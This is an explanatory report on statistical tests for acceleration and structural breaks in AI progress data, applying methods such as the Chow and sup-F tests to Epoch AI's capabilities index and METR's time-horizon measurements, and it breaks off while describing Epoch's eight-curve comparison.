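# Statistical detection of acceleration and structural breaks in AI progress data

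## What counts as acceleration, and what do the data look like?

Researchers usually track AI progress by scoring each new model and plotting the scores against release dates to find a trend. The scores come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking rule. Forecasters want to know whether the trend has steepened, partly because some of them expect progress to speed up once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives that possibility as a reason to build a detector for acceleration.

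Statisticians know this problem from economics and factory quality control, where they search data for "structural breaks" or "change points". AI data are hard to analyze this way because the series are short, each point is uncertain, and some series use a unit of measurement that comes from a statistical model.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A rate of progress is the change in a series per unit of time: points per year on an index, or doublings per year for something that grows by multiplication. Acceleration means a lasting rise in that rate, measured on a stated scale. The date at which the trend changes is the breakpoint, and the slope ratio is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. A level shift is different: a one-off jump, after which the series climbs at its old rate from a higher floor. One equation covers both cases:

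y(t) = a + b·t + δ·[t > τ] + c·max(0, t − τ) + noise

τ is the breakpoint, b is the rate before it, and the square bracket equals 1 after the breakpoint and 0 before it. A level shift of size δ leaves c at zero. Acceleration means c is positive, and the ratio of the new slope to the old one is (b + c)/b.

An invented index has risen by 2 points a quarter and now stands at 108. The table gives its next four values under three hypotheses, along with invented readings whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points.

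| Quarter | No change | Jump of 3 points | Rate doubles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 113 | 112 | 113 |
| 2 | 112 | 115 | 116 | 115 |
| 3 | 114 | 117 | 120 | 119 |
| 4 | 116 | 119 | 124 | 123 |

In the first two quarters, the jump and the doubled rate differ by only one point. An analyst who fits a line through 108, 113 and 115 in the jump column gets 3.5 points a quarter, an apparent slope ratio of 1.75, although the underlying rate never changed. With all four quarters, the ratio falls to 1.3. The distinction matters for forecasts because after two years the index is 3 points above the old trend with the jump and 16 points above it with the doubled rate.

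### Terms for weighing the evidence

A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first two readings in the table give a ratio of 0.78 for the doubled rate against the jump, which slightly favours the jump. The ratio is 1.13 after three quarters, which is almost no evidence either way, and 7.4 after four, which favours the doubled rate. In practice, the evidence would be weaker than this. The calculation treats the old trend, the date of the break and the size of both changes as known, but an analyst has to estimate them from the same few points.

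Comparing fit alone also favors a bent line over a straight one, because its extra parameters let it fit at least as well whether or not the trend really changed. Two standard scores penalize extra parameters. For a model with k parameters, n data points and a maximum likelihood of L, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L. Lower is better on both. Suppose the bent line needs two more parameters than the straight one, a date and a new slope. In a series of 18 points, its maximum likelihood must then be more than 7.4 times the straight line's to get a better AIC, and more than 18 times to get a better BIC.

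A false alarm occurs when a test signals a change but the underlying rate has not changed. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. For a given method and amount of data, lowering the threshold for signaling a change increases power but also causes more false alarms. If a test has 30% power to detect a change of a certain size, a negative result is weak evidence that no such change happened, because the test would miss a real change of that size 70% of the time. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repetitions.

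### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks make poor long-run yardsticks. A weak model and a hopeless one both score near 0%, a good model and an excellent one both score near 100%, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reckons that most benchmarks reach that ceiling within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method, which Ho and colleagues describe, rests on one equation:

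score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the share of a benchmark's marks that a model earns. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability grows. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With α = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

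Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores determine how much harder the new one is, so models tested only on the new benchmark can be placed on the same scale. Because the method depends on this overlap, it leaves out any model with three or fewer benchmark results.

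The scale has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The choice is as arbitrary as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A rate of "14 points a year" therefore means little by itself, but the slope ratio doesn't depend on the anchor numbers, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor and shifting it changes neither.

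### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, each labelled with the time a skilled person needs for it. A model typically tries each task eight times and passes or fails each time. METR then fits this curve, in a form that its note of March 2026 sets out:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

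Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the model succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. METR picks the h and β that maximise the likelihood of the observed passes and failures, and it gives each related task less weight so that a large family of near-duplicates doesn't dominate the fit. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, randomly resampling the tasks and attempts many times, refitting the curve each time and recording how much h varies.

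The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty independently of the fit, by timing how long tasks take people, so the horizon is in hours and minutes and its scale needs no anchor.

### Efficiency estimates and release dates

Efficiency estimates track how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ho and colleagues write C = k·ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain in capability per unit increase in ln F, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimate an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which uses the same training recipe for models of different sizes. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so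 the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The range around that figure runs from 1x to 50x, mostly because k is in the denominator of an exponent and its estimated value differs between model families. LLaMA 2 gives k = 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4x (95% interval 1 to 10); LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a gain of 20x (7 to 50). If the logarithmic rate of efficiency progress doubled, 6x a year would become 36x, which is still within the current range. Direct comparisons between models are even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which annualises to a 240-million-fold gain.

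Release dates are the only series with almost no measurement error, but companies choose them. They are also the horizontal axis of every other series, so a company that holds back a finished model for three months moves its point three months to the right and changes the slope of the trend before and after that point.

### Where the noise comes from

Most tests for acceleration use the frontier series, the scores of models that beat every earlier model when they appeared. Epoch AI's full table has well over a hundred models, but only 18 are in this series, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Only five of those came out before September 2024, and the first two are almost a year apart. The size of the full table therefore overstates how much evidence it contains about the frontier.

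Each score is also uncertain. The same table puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record holder, at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The newer model leads by less than a point, but its interval is more than six points wide, equivalent to five or six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Older models' scores can also change, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. An earlier edition had o3 at about 144 and the later one has it at 147, although both fix GPT-5 at 150. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

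Capability estimates are even less certain when models have nearly mastered a test. On the S-curve with α = 1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70 units, so a single faulty answer key can change the estimate a great deal near the top. The time horizon has a similar ceiling because none of METR's tasks runs longer than 30 hours, and near that ceiling the results depend heavily on the analyst's choices. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models moved less. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, though most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR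 estimates that four in five individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. The latest points are the least reliable, which makes recent acceleration hard to test for because such a test depends heavily on them.

Tracking only record scores introduces its own upward bias, because a model enters the frontier series by outscoring every earlier model, and a lucky error helps it do so. Suppose two models are equally good and each score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, roughly what Epoch's recent intervals imply. The higher score will on average be 1.1 points above the true value. With ten equally good models, it will be 2.9 points above. Releasing more models can therefore raise the record even if none of them is better, and a steady increase in the number of competing models can make the trend look faster. A lucky record also takes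 time to correct, because later models of similar ability that score below it never enter the series.

Errors that many models share are harder to spot, since adding more models does not average them away. Scoring every model 2 points too high leaves the slope unchanged, but scoring only the models of one period too high tilts it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes how this could happen. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes (α) about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the models then arriving. METR's suite has a comparable change where very short tasks give way to longer ones. If the equations handle such changes badly, both series bend upwards there even if the models keep improving at the same pace. The essay rightly calls its own evidence far from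 conclusive, since the newer benchmarks would also have steeper slopes if the fit had allowed for them correctly. But the possibility casts doubt on the speed-up reported for 2024, and it weakens any argument that treats the two series as independent confirmation.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose that the best time horizon in five successive years is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. In hours per year, progress accelerates throughout, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In doublings per year it never changes. A monotone rescaling, meaning one that keeps the order of the models but may stretch some parts of the scale more than others, can create acceleration or remove it. Write the new scale as y = g(C). Then, with primes on C for change over time and primes on g for change along the old scale,

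y″ = g′(C)·C″ + g″(C)·(C′)²

Even when C climbs in a straight line, so that C″ is zero, the last term remains wherever g is curved.

A sharp kink survives rescaling better than a gradual curve does. At the breakpoint, a smooth rescaling g multiplies the slopes on both sides by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But a fit uses months or years of data on each side, and over such spans a few noisy points on a gentle curve look much like a kink. A rescaling that has a kink, such as one caused by a bad join between an old test and a new one, produces a false break.

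The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the S-curve. A rise from 27% to 88% counts as three units because the curve is logistic. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. The S-curve was 18 points better on both AIC and BIC (each model had 253 parameters, so the penalties cancelled), but the clipped line had a slightly smaller cross-validation error on scores held out from the fit. It is therefore unclear which shape is right. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

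Still, there is a decent case for using both series, provided the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* provides much of the case for the horizon, despite its title. It cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3. People's completion times are also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a more able person takes a constant fraction of the time a less able one takes. The errors in METR's data are multiplicative too, which makes the logarithmic scale convenient for fitting lines. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who cares about economic output may reasonably hold that twice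 the task length is twice the capability, and therefore that steady doubling is already acceleration.

Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This has some support, because the frontier rises in a nearly straight line even though the fit uses no dates or compute figures. The ECI also agrees fairly well with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and when the public index launched, 5 ECI points matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranking, by the essay's calculation. A high correlation therefore mostly confirms the order of the models and is little evidence about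 the spacing between them.

The scales are fixed measures on which past progress has been fairly regular, so a departure from the trend can stand out. A claim of acceleration is a claim about ECI points per year or time-horizon doublings per year. Extending it to "capability" in any wider sense requires a further argument about how those units relate to it.

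## How much data does it take to see a change in slope?

Once an analyst has chosen a scale, the time needed to tell whether the slope has changed depends on the size of the change, the noise in the scores and how often new records appear. It also depends on how much the analyst already knows about the old trend and the date of the break. The waiting times below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

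### Testing a date chosen in advance

The standard model is a broken line:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

This is the earlier equation without the level shift, so the two pieces meet at the breakpoint τ. Here d stands for the change in slope. Suppose the analyst picks τ before looking at the scores, perhaps because a company announced a new training method that day. Testing for acceleration then means testing whether d = 0. The analyst fits a straight line and a broken one, adds up the squared gaps between the readings and each line, and calls the totals S₀ and S₁. The test statistic is

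F = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₁/(n − 3))

where n is the number of readings and 3 is the number of coefficients (a, b and d). This is a form of the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on econometrics, gives the general version. With 18 readings, F must exceed 4.54 to keep false alarms at 5%. The square root of F is the size of the estimated d divided by its standard error. An analyst who cares only about speed-ups can therefore use a one-sided test, which signals when the estimate is more than 1.75 standard errors above zero.

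### The shortest possible wait

In an unrealistically easy case, the analyst knows the old trend exactly, the date of the break and the standard deviation of the errors, σ, and the errors are independent. If the slope increases by d at the break, the series is on average d·s above the old trend at time s after it. The best estimate of d weights each reading in proportion to s and has a standard error of σ/√(Σs²). If f record-setting models appear per year over the T years after the break, Σs² is roughly f·T³/3.

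A one-sided test signals when the estimate is z₁ standard errors above zero. To reach the desired power, the true d must be z₁ + z₂ standard errors, where z₂ is the extra margin that stops bad luck from hiding the change too often. Setting d equal to that and solving for T gives

T ≈ [3((z₁ + z₂)σ/d)²/f]^(1/3)

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ + z₂ = 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49. Epoch AI's frontier series has 18 records in 39 months, so f = 6 per year is close to the actual pace. The example uses σ = 1.5 index points, which is slightly optimistic, since Epoch's recent intervals imply about 1.9.

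A rise from 8 to 15 points a year, about the size of the speed-up reported for 2024, gives d = 7 and T = 0.52 years, or about six months. A rise from 15 to 30 points a year takes just under four months to detect. Both changes roughly double the slope, but the second takes less time to detect because T depends on the difference between the slopes, which is about twice as large.

| Months until 80% power | 8 to 15 points a year | 15 to 30 points a year |
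|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.5, six records a year | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Noise doubled | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Twelve records a year | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Doubling the noise lengthens the wait to detect a change in slope by 59%, while doubling the release frequency shortens it by only 21%. Offsetting twice the noise would take four times as many records.

The formula treats a few separate models as a continuous stream, so it needs checking against exact sums. If a record-setting model appears every two months, starting two months after the break, the power to detect the smaller change is 54% after the second model (four months) and 90% after the third (six months). For the larger change, power is 51% after the first model (two months) and 98% after the second (four months). The approximation is good, although power actually rises in steps as each model appears.

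Simulations by Ho and colleagues provide a partial, independent check on the formula. When they raised the noise in artificial benchmark data eightfold, their detector took 4.1 times as long on average to flag an acceleration, close to the formula's prediction of 8^(2/3) = 4. However, the size of the acceleration made little difference in their simulations, whereas in the formula it matters as much as the noise. The agreement on noise may be partly luck, because their detector uses a different test, which compares the ratio of two fitted slopes with a fixed threshold.

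### Estimating the old trend

Nobody knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from A years of earlier records, arriving at the same pace f, the wait T satisfies

1/T = 1/T₀ − 1/A

where T₀ is the wait in the easy case. With two years of earlier data, the wait for the rise from 8 to 15 goes from 6.3 months to 8.5. With one year it is 13 months. With only six months of earlier data the test never reaches 80% power, however long the analyst waits, because later models make the new slope more precise but do nothing for the old one. This is a real problem for the frontier series, which has only five records before September 2024.

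The broken line also assumes that the series did not jump at τ. If the analyst allows for a jump, the height of the new readings above the old trend no longer counts as evidence of a new slope, and only their steepness does. Even if the analyst knows the old trend exactly, allowing for a jump quadruples the variance of the estimate of d and lengthens the wait from six months to ten.

### Searching for the date

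Usually the analyst doesn't know τ either, and picks the date where the chart seems to bend. The Chow test is then invalid, because noise produces a bend somewhere in almost any series and the analyst has picked the place where it produced the biggest one.

The economist Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that analysts calculate F for every possible date and use the largest value, a procedure now called the sup-F test. It saw little use for three decades because nobody had worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. Donald Andrews did so in 1993, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives more accurate critical values from 100,000 simulations. For one coefficient and 5% false alarms, the critical value is 3.79 when the date is fixed at the middle of the series, 8.68 when the analyst searches the middle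 70% of dates, and 9.71 for the middle 90%. In the 70% case, the estimated change has to be 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9. If the intercept may change along with the slope, the critical value for the middle 70% is 11.72.

These figures do not carry over exactly to a broken trend. Hansen notes that the theory assumes explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable level, whereas calendar time only increases. Also, when the two lines have to meet at the break, neighbouring break dates give very similar fits, so the search has fewer chances to find a fluke. The critical value for a search over the middle 70% of the series is about 6.4, based on a standard bound on how often a smooth random curve crosses a threshold. For the one-sided test, z₁ rises from 1.645 to about 2.25. An analyst who searches for the break date but keeps the fixed-date threshold of 3.84 would get a false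 alarm in up to 19% of long series, instead of the intended 5%.

The published tables of significance thresholds are too lenient for short series. Hansen tests for a break in a regression for US economic growth, using about 200 quarters of data. Andrews's theory gives a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no break) of 0.008. When Hansen instead simulates many series with no break and repeats the whole search on each, the p-value rises to 0.106, so the apparent break is no longer significant. The frontier series is less than a tenth as long, so a threshold from simulating the search is much safer than one from the tables.

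The search also has to exclude both ends of the series, because otherwise the test statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer (*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane*, 2019). The usual rule leaves out 15% at each end, or about six months of a 39-month series. A standard search therefore cannot place a break in the latest half-year, where people most want to look. Narrower margins produce more false alarms. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 652 months of data without a break and applied a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was about 6% with 15% margins and nearly 9% with 5% margins.

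Andrews also devised a test for the end of a series, which checks whether the latest readings deviate more from the fitted model than earlier stretches of the same length did. van Norden measured its power on simulated quarterly data resembling Canadian output per worker, which was growing at 1.4% a year. It took about six quarters to have an even chance of detecting a doubling of that growth rate, and about five years for a 50% rise. Those results are optimistic because van Norden gave the test the true break date. Noisier readings can also trigger the test when the trend hasn't changed. In the real Canadian data, evidence for a break in early 1999 disappeared after the output figures were revised in May 2002. Epoch's index could have the same problem because new benchmark results change old scores.

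*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extends the theory to series with several breaks at unknown dates. In the sequential version, the analyst finds the best single break, splits the series there and tests each part again. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes the accompanying rule that every segment must contain a minimum share of the data. With 18 records and a 15% minimum, a segment could contain only three models. Fitting a separate intercept and slope to three points leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. The Bai–Perron method is sound, but the frontier series is too short for it to be very useful.

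A large sup-F is evidence against a single straight line, but it doesn't show whether the rate changed suddenly or rose gradually. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) notes that the classical tests assume a straight trend within each segment. Two lines fit a smooth upward curve better than one line does, so a gradual rise can also produce a significant result.

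### Errors that persist

The calculations so far assume that each model's error is independent. But models from the same period can share errors, so one high reading tends to follow another. An analyst who allows for this correlation has to wait longer to detect a change in slope, but ignoring it raises the false alarm rate.

The next table adds these complications one at a time. It gives the month in which a test reaches 80% power, with σ = 1.5 and a record every two months. For the larger change, the test would reach 80% power in the month shown if the model due that month arrives on time.

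| What the analyst allows for | 8 to 15 points a year | 15 to 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend and date both known | 6 | 4 |
| Old trend estimated from two years of records | 8 | 4 |
| Date found by searching as well | 10 | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors as well | 14 | 6 |

Even the last row is optimistic, because it treats the noise level and the correlation as known. The complications also compound, so that with σ = 3 and independent errors, the ten months in the third row become 22. The table also describes a single test at the end of the wait. Testing after every release requires an even higher threshold.

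Errors may also never fade. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a fixed step (the drift) and a random shock, so every later value includes that shock. Part of AI progress plausibly works this way, because a useful discovery can raise the capability of every later model, whereas a mismeasured benchmark score affects only one reading.

Suppose a series has a drift of 8 points a year, with six models a year and a shock with a standard deviation of 1.5 points at each model. It will grow at an annual rate of 15 points or more in about 9% of six-month periods, although the drift never changes. The series doesn't tend to return to the old line afterwards, so on a chart it looks like a trend with a break. Detecting a real rise in drift from 8 to 15 with 80% power takes 1.7 years of data after the change, even if the analyst knows the old drift and the date of the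 change. If the analyst has to estimate the old drift from two years of data, it takes more than 11 years. More frequent releases would not help unless they reduced the total size of the shocks over a year, because the estimate of the drift uses only the first and last values of each period.

A trend with a break can also be mistaken for a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, shows that if a series fluctuates around such a trend, the standard tests cannot reject a random walk, however long the series is. Perron then allows for a change of level in 1929 in one set of economic series and a change of slope after 1973 in US output. With those breaks in the model, the tests reject a random walk for most of the series. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, object that Perron treated the break dates as given.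 The same objection applies to a Chow test on a date picked from the chart.

A significant broken-line test on AI data therefore depends on the assumption that shocks fade. An analyst with 18 records has little hope of testing that assumption, and should report the result under both models, one where shocks fade and one where they persist. If the result is significant only when shocks fade, the evidence for acceleration is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

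### Dating the break

The usual estimate of the breakpoint is the date that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. A 90% interval for that date has its usual meaning only if the series has a break. The calculation produces a date and an interval even when there is no break, so the interval cannot replace a test for whether a break exists.

The interval is often wide because the old and new lines start from the same point. If the slope rises by 7 points a year, the lines are only 0.6 points apart after a month, well within the noise. For a broken line with independent errors, the standard error of the date is approximately

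(2σ/d)·√((1/T + 1/A)/f)

With σ = 1.5, six records a year, two years of data before the break and one year after it, the 90% interval for the break date is about 4 months either side of the estimate. For a smaller rise in slope, from 8 to 12 points a year, the interval is more than 7 months either side.

Even these widths may be too small, since such formulas work best for large breaks and long series. The interval can also depend heavily on the method, as it does in Hansen's data on US economic growth. The estimated break is in the last quarter of 1980, and the standard method, due to Jushan Bai, gives a 90% interval from spring 1979 to spring 1982. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that such intervals miss the true date too often when breaks are small or moderate. Their alternative interval runs from spring 1981 to spring 2011, which is thirty years long and doesn't contain the estimate.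 Hansen is unsure whether the Elliott–Müller intervals are too wide, and recommends calculating both. He also notes that the sum of squared residuals has no clear minimum here, as one would expect from a weak break or none at all.

Even the narrower interval for AI, about eight months, would span four record-setting models at the current pace, so the date alone could not show which of them began the faster trend.

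## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, at least on the measures forecasters use most. Record scores have climbed steeply and in a nearly straight line since early 2024. The rate before 2024 is much less certain because there is little good data from that period, and the estimated size of the speed-up depends heavily on that earlier rate.

### The break in Epoch's index

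Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to its capabilities index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record on release. Epoch tested 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates to find the best fit, and bootstrapped the models to calculate the intervals below.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
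| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The broken line scores better than a straight one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch converts the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise the probability of a break from 50% to about 85%. That figure is rough because the derivation of BIC assumes that every parameter is defined under both hypotheses, and there is no break date if there was no break. The broken line also had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled frontier series, and the better BIC in about 80%. A bend that arose by chance would also persist in most resampled series, so those percentages are not the probability that the break is real.

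The break narrowly passes the sup-F test, a stricter check, at the 5% level. Epoch's AIC values imply an F of about 10. The threshold is about 6.4 when searching for a break date in a long series, but about 9.4 with only 17 points and Epoch's wider search. The p-value is about 0.04. These calculations assume evenly spaced records and independent errors.

Only six of the seventeen records came before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. The public index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores, but Epoch relaxed that rule to lengthen the series. The early scores are very uncertain. DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, scores 104, with a 90% interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

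Epoch reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the early models. The break remains, but the ratio of the new slope to the old one becomes much larger. Refitting the line to Epoch's published records from GPT-4 onward gives a rate of under 3 points a year before the break and about 16 after it. The earlier rate depends almost entirely on GPT-4's score of 125.8, because the next record, Claude 3 Opus, came 50 weeks later and was only 0.8 points higher. The twelve records from Claude 3 Opus onward lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. Extended back to GPT-4's release in March 2023, that line gives a score of 112, which is below GPT-4's entire 90% interval of 115 to 133. Measurement error in GPT-4's score alone is therefore unlikely to explain the break.

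However, the bend could be the end of a pause. From Gopher to GPT-4, the frontier rose 22 points in 15 months, or about 17 points a year, which is as fast as the rise after April 2024. On these scores, progress was fast until March 2023, almost stopped for a year and then resumed. A line with one break can't follow that path, so it averages the fast and slow stretches into a rate of 8.3 points a year before the break. Gopher's score is too uncertain to settle the matter, because at the top of its interval the early rate falls to 13 points a year. A steady drift with lasting shocks could also produce this pattern, but Epoch's straight and broken lines both treat deviations from the trend as temporary.

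Ho and colleagues ran a similar fit on the index's original scale and found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, with the break in April 2024. This is equivalent to a rise from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on the public index. The slope ratio is 1.95, just below the 2 they require to count an acceleration as detected. That threshold is already loose, since it gave false alarms in 38% of their simulations without a change. Their result adds little independent support to Epoch's, because both analyses use Epoch's benchmark collection and mostly the same frontier models.

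Ho and colleagues also tested a simple forecast. They fitted a straight line to the frontier up to the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's records. They chose that date because on 12 September OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They acknowledge that this choice makes the forecast look as bad as possible.

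### The evidence from time horizons

Epoch AI also fitted a broken line to the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, smaller and later than the one in the index. October 2024 is outside the 90% interval for the index's break date, but the METR date is uncertain too, so the two series could still have sped up at the same time.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. It also raised the possibility of a faster trend in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later results, points out that this estimate used only six data points. Another check in METR's paper, which left out its set of very short tasks, suggested little change, with growth from 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

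The case became stronger over the following year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added new models and a larger set of tasks, and gave these doubling times:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The rate since 2024 is 2.2 times the rate for the full series. The ratio to the rate before 2024 would be larger, because the full series includes the fast years. But METR had already noticed the possible speed-up before it calculated the rate since 2024, so the starting date was not chosen independently of the data. METR's correction of March 2026 makes little difference, since even a 20% cut to the values at the end of the period would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93.

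The change in METR's task suite matters more. Epoch's 40% figure comes from the older suite, on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. In METR's January 2026 table, which uses the new suite, the same models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. The gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9 although neither model had changed, so part of the faster trend comes from the new suite. The new tasks may well measure long horizons better, but the size of the speed-up is hard to estimate precisely when it depends this much on the choice of tasks.

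The series also has gaps. According to METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR skips some models and measures others long after release. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* looked at the horizon for 80% success, instead of the usual 50%, and saw stagnation after GPT-4, a quick rise as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a return to the earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. That pattern would be closer to a level shift than to lasting acceleration. The reader only inspected a chart, so a formal fit to the 80% series would be a useful test.

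### Comparing eight curves

Epoch's first analysis compared a broken line only with a straight one, and so could not distinguish a sudden break from a gradual upward curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compares eight curves by how well each predicts data it has not seen. It applies them to four measures:

- the capabilities index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
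- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from question-by-question results on several tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data by least squares.

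| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, chosen by BIC | The rate may change on one date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
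| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch prepares each dataset in four ways. The first keeps only models that set a record. The second keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. This removes the bias that comes from selecting record scores. The third assigns each day the best score available at the time. The fourth also uses daily values but draws a straight line from one record to the next, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

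Epoch then tests how well each curve forecasts. For the capabilities index, it fits each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicts the later scores, then adds the next observation, refits and predicts again until the end of the series. The first cutoffs for the other measures are January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step, Epoch calculates the root-mean-square prediction error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month window in advance as the main one. A curve that bends to fit noise in the early data will usually predict the next six months badly, so the test penalizes unnecessary flexibility without counting parameters.

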